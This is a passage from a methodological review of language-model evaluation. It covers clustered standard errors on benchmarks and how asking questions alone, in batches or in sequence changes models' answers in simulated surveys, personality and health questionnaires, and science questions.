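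The correlation remains when the model answers each question alone, because the questions still share a story. With clustered standard errors, the researcher doesn't have to guess $r$, but estimates the correlation from the data by adding up the products of the errors for every pair of questions about the same story. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. The last column here is a rough calculation from the formula above, which assumes all groups are the same size.

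| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems in several languages | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 0.1 |

DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, but the correction is large for DROP and small for RACE-H. Its size depends on the number of questions per passage as well as on the correlation, so a researcher can't use the figure from a similar benchmark.

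A story score avoids this problem because each story contributes one result, but it leaves fewer results to average. With 100 stories, a story score of 50% has a standard error of five points. An average accuracy of 80% on five questions per story has a standard error of about three points if answers about the same story have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher who ignored the clustering would report 1.8 points. Results from different question sets may not be independent either, because sets can share a conversation. FANToM's 870 question sets come from only 256 conversations, so several sets often share one.

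Clustering matters just as much when comparing questions asked alone with questions asked in sequence. If both conditions use the same stories, the experimenter should calculate the difference in score for each question and cluster these differences by story. If the two scores for a question have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. The calculations are old and simple, but *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for them, argues that language-model researchers have lacked a standard tool that works directly with tables of individual questions.

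## Survey questions asked alone, in a batch and in sequence

Hardly anyone has asked models the same story questions both alone and in sequence, but survey researchers have made this comparison on a large scale with survey questions. They simulate respondents by giving a language model a description of a person and having it answer a questionnaire as that person might. Survey questions suit the comparison because each one makes sense without the others.

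Kreutner and colleagues had ten open-weight models stand in for 7,530 participants in the American National Election Study. The models were given each person's age, race, gender, education, income, ideology, party and a few other facts. They then rated 16 parties and social groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and women, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Each model was run with three ways of presenting the questions and three random seeds for each, which produced 10.8 million answers in total.

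### Two ways to be close to people

The first measure is the error per respondent, the average gap between the model's rating and the real person's rating. The second is the Wasserstein distance, which ignores who gave which answer. Within a group of similar people, the human ratings and the model's ratings are each sorted from lowest to highest and paired in that order, and the distance is the average gap between the pairs.

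Suppose two people rate a group 20 and 80, and the model, answering for them, rates it 80 and 20. The error per respondent is 60 points, but the distance between the two sets of ratings is zero because both contain one 20 and one 80. If the model answers 50 for both people, the error falls to 30 and the distance rises to 30.

The table shows six of the ten models. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Error: alone / batch / sequence | Distance: alone / batch / sequence |
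|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.9 / 17.7 / 18.2 | 14.7 / 13.6 / 14.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.3 / 17.7 / 17.7 | 15.2 / 13.7 / 13.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.0 / 17.9 / 17.6 | 15.2 / 14.3 / 14.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.2 / 19.7 / 21.0 | 14.6 / 12.2 / 11.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.9 / 21.9 / 21.0 | 16.4 / 17.6 / 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.7 / 30.2 / 30.9 | 27.5 / 18.2 / 18.7 |

For the three largest models, the presentation barely affects the error per respondent, but it has more effect on the distance between the model's distributions and the human ones. Compared with asking each question alone, asking in a batch brought Llama-3.3-70B's distributions about 8% closer to the human ones, and asking in sequence brought them about 4% closer. The largest improvement was on the question about gays and lesbians, where the model's ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, as people's ratings did.

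Results varied among the small models. Llama-3.2-1B was far worse on both measures when it got each question alone, while Gemma 3 4B did best that way. Phi-4-mini had the smallest distance of any model when it answered in sequence, but its ratings correlated slightly less with real people's ratings than when it answered alone (0.48 against 0.52). In sequence, its overall spread of opinion was more realistic, but it was no better at predicting who held which opinion.

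A story benchmark compares each answer with a key, so the error per respondent is closer to a benchmark score. Comparing questions asked alone with questions asked in sequence is also cleaner than comparing either with batches, because Kreutner and colleagues had to change the output instructions for batches so that one response could hold 16 ratings.

### What each presentation costs

Kreutner and colleagues recommend batches as the default for long descriptions of people, after a check that the model does equally well with them. Their main reason is cost. These are the figures for Llama-3.3-70B, with tokens per simulated person and the time for the whole run on two H100 processors:

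| | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Batch | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1 h 35 min |
| Sequence | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9 h 29 min |

Asking alone repeats the description and instructions 16 times, while a batch includes them once. A sequence repeats them too, and also sends all the earlier questions and answers again with each new question. If a single prompt has $b$ tokens and each earlier question and answer adds $d$, then $n$ questions in sequence take

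$$nb + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

input tokens. Here $b$ is 268, and the extra 3,928 tokens imply that $d$ is about 33.

The second term grows with the square of the number of questions, but it is small for most stories. With a 300-token prompt and five questions, asking each question alone takes 1,500 input tokens and asking them in sequence takes about 1,830, or 22% more. The extra tokens are therefore a weak reason to avoid sequences on story benchmarks, unless the model writes long answers that stay in the context.

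Batching also saves money with newer models. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and GPT-4.1 on four large surveys. Batching cut the input tokens per question by 58% on average and made the models between 3.3 and 14 times faster.

Accuracy rose as well, in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and amount of background information. The models had to predict a real respondent's answers from a description of that person and some of their other answers. On the World Values Survey, for example, Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy rose from 50.9% to 54.4% with one known answer supplied per question.

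Batching changed the information the model had as well as the presentation. Each question came with one known answer, so in a batch of eight the model could use all eight known answers for every question. Li, Wang and colleagues also put related questions together and placed the ones they expected to be easiest first. Accuracy fell when they grouped the questions at random instead. To find out how much the model gains from its own earlier answers, an experimenter would have to give it the same eight known answers when asking each question alone.

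### Answers that belong to the same person

A simulated survey can match the distribution of people's answers to each question even if none of its respondents gives the same combination of answers as a real person. Suppose half of a population is satisfied and happy, and the other half is neither. A model could make half of its respondents satisfied but unhappy, and the other half happy but dissatisfied. Both questions would have the right distribution, but no simulated respondent would match a real one.

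When a model answers each question in a separate context, its answers can be related only through what the prompts have in common. The prompts share the story when the questions are about a story, and the description of the person when the questions come from a survey. A few facts about someone leave out most of what makes their answers consistent with one another.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to answer surveys, either one question at a time or in sequence. One survey was about values and the other about teachers' confidence in their work. To measure how well answers hang together, they used Cronbach's alpha, which for $r$ questions with answers $Y_1, \ldots, Y_r$ is

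$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j Y_j\right)}\right).$$

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances, and alpha is 0. If two questions always get the same answer, the variance of the sum is twice the sum of the variances, and alpha is 1.

On the values survey, for people from countries not in the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's alpha differed from the human value by an average of 0.49 when it answered each question alone and 0.09 when it answered in sequence. Asking in sequence brought alpha closer to the human value in all 12 settings that Huang and colleagues tested, but it made the distributions for single questions worse in 11 of them. It also made whole combinations of answers more realistic on the teacher survey but less realistic on the values survey.

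This seems to contradict the QSTN results, where a sequence usually improved the distributions. Training is a likely reason. Kreutner and colleagues used models without special training on surveys, whose distributions were far from accurate when questions were asked alone, which left much to improve. Huang and colleagues had trained their models to match people on single questions, and a history could easily make that match worse. The two versions of their models were also trained differently, so the history may not explain the whole difference.

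They could get both benefits by having one model generate complete questionnaires, then selecting a set in which the share of each answer matched the predictions of a model trained on single questions. The selected questionnaires had the most accurate alpha in every setting, and their single-question distributions were usually about as good as those from asking each question alone.

### Recognising the questionnaire

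Several questions together can also reveal what kind of test they come from. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire. They varied the number of items per prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new context for each prompt.

GPT-4 scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism, when each prompt contained 20 survey items instead of one. The average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Increasing the number of items from one to ten shifted scores by 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2.

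This effect can occur without earlier answers. When Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single item and told it the item came from a personality survey, its answers shifted about as much as when it got five items at once. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could also identify the survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. The models may have given more flattering answers because the items looked like a personality test. Rewording all the items in the negative cut GPT-4's shift by about half, so a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content can't explain all of it.

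O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a similar pattern when four older OpenAI models played a random member of the public. The models answered questionnaires about anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle, with the items asked either alone or all together. In 14 of 16 cases, they gave healthier answers when the items were asked together. For example, GPT-4o mini's anxiety score fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21. The average in a large German sample was about 3.

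Answers to isolated items aren't necessarily more honest than answers to a full questionnaire. GPT-4o scored 13.5 out of 27 for depression when it got the items alone, exactly the midpoint of the scale. It may have avoided the extremes because a single item gave it so little context. That explanation doesn't fit the alcohol questionnaire, where GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it got all the items together. O'Malley acknowledges that the study can't separate a model's recognition of the test from other effects of a longer prompt.

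Several questions about who saw what may also help a model recognize a story as a false-belief test. If the model then gives the familiar answer, it should do better on a standard story and worse on an altered one, such as the story with see-through containers. An experimenter could check this by telling the model what kind of test it is taking while still asking each question alone.

### Earlier questions on other subjects

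Hankache and colleagues asked six models 198 science questions, which, unlike survey questions, have an answer key. The science questions came after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of chat or of multiple-choice questions with answers, on either scientific subjects or others such as history and law.

Gemini Flash's score fell the most, from 47.6% with no history to 12.8% after 64,000 tokens of questions on non-scientific subjects. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a loss of scientific ability can't be the whole explanation. Hankache and colleagues found that models often answered in the wrong format, and the scoring program then failed to read their answers. Repeating the instructions brought Gemini Flash back to 43.8% and also helped GPT-4o.

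Earlier science questions, shown with their answers, didn't help either. After 4,000 tokens of them, with the instructions repeated, all six models scored between 0.3 and 5.7 points lower than with no history, though most of these differences are small enough to be chance. A history probably helps only if something in it bears on the question being asked, as the awareness answer does in SimpleToM.

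These histories are also much longer than those on a story benchmark, where five questions with short answers take up a few hundred tokens at most. The losses after 64,000 tokens are therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy would drop over a story sequence. Repeating the instructions with each question easily avoids the formatting problem. The experiment used the same supplied answers for every model, so it doesn't show what happens when a model's own mistakes are in the history.

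### Consistent answers and correct answers

The survey results are good evidence that how questions are presented can change a model's answers, even when no question depends on another. They are much weaker evidence that asking questions in sequence would help a model reason about a story. Someone who feels warmly towards Democrats usually feels warmly towards liberals, but the second rating doesn't follow logically from the first. A model that keeps its ratings consistent with earlier ones may look more like a real person without having inferred anything.

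In a story, the same tendency can produce errors, as when a model wrongly repeats "pantry" for what Anne thinks Sally thinks.
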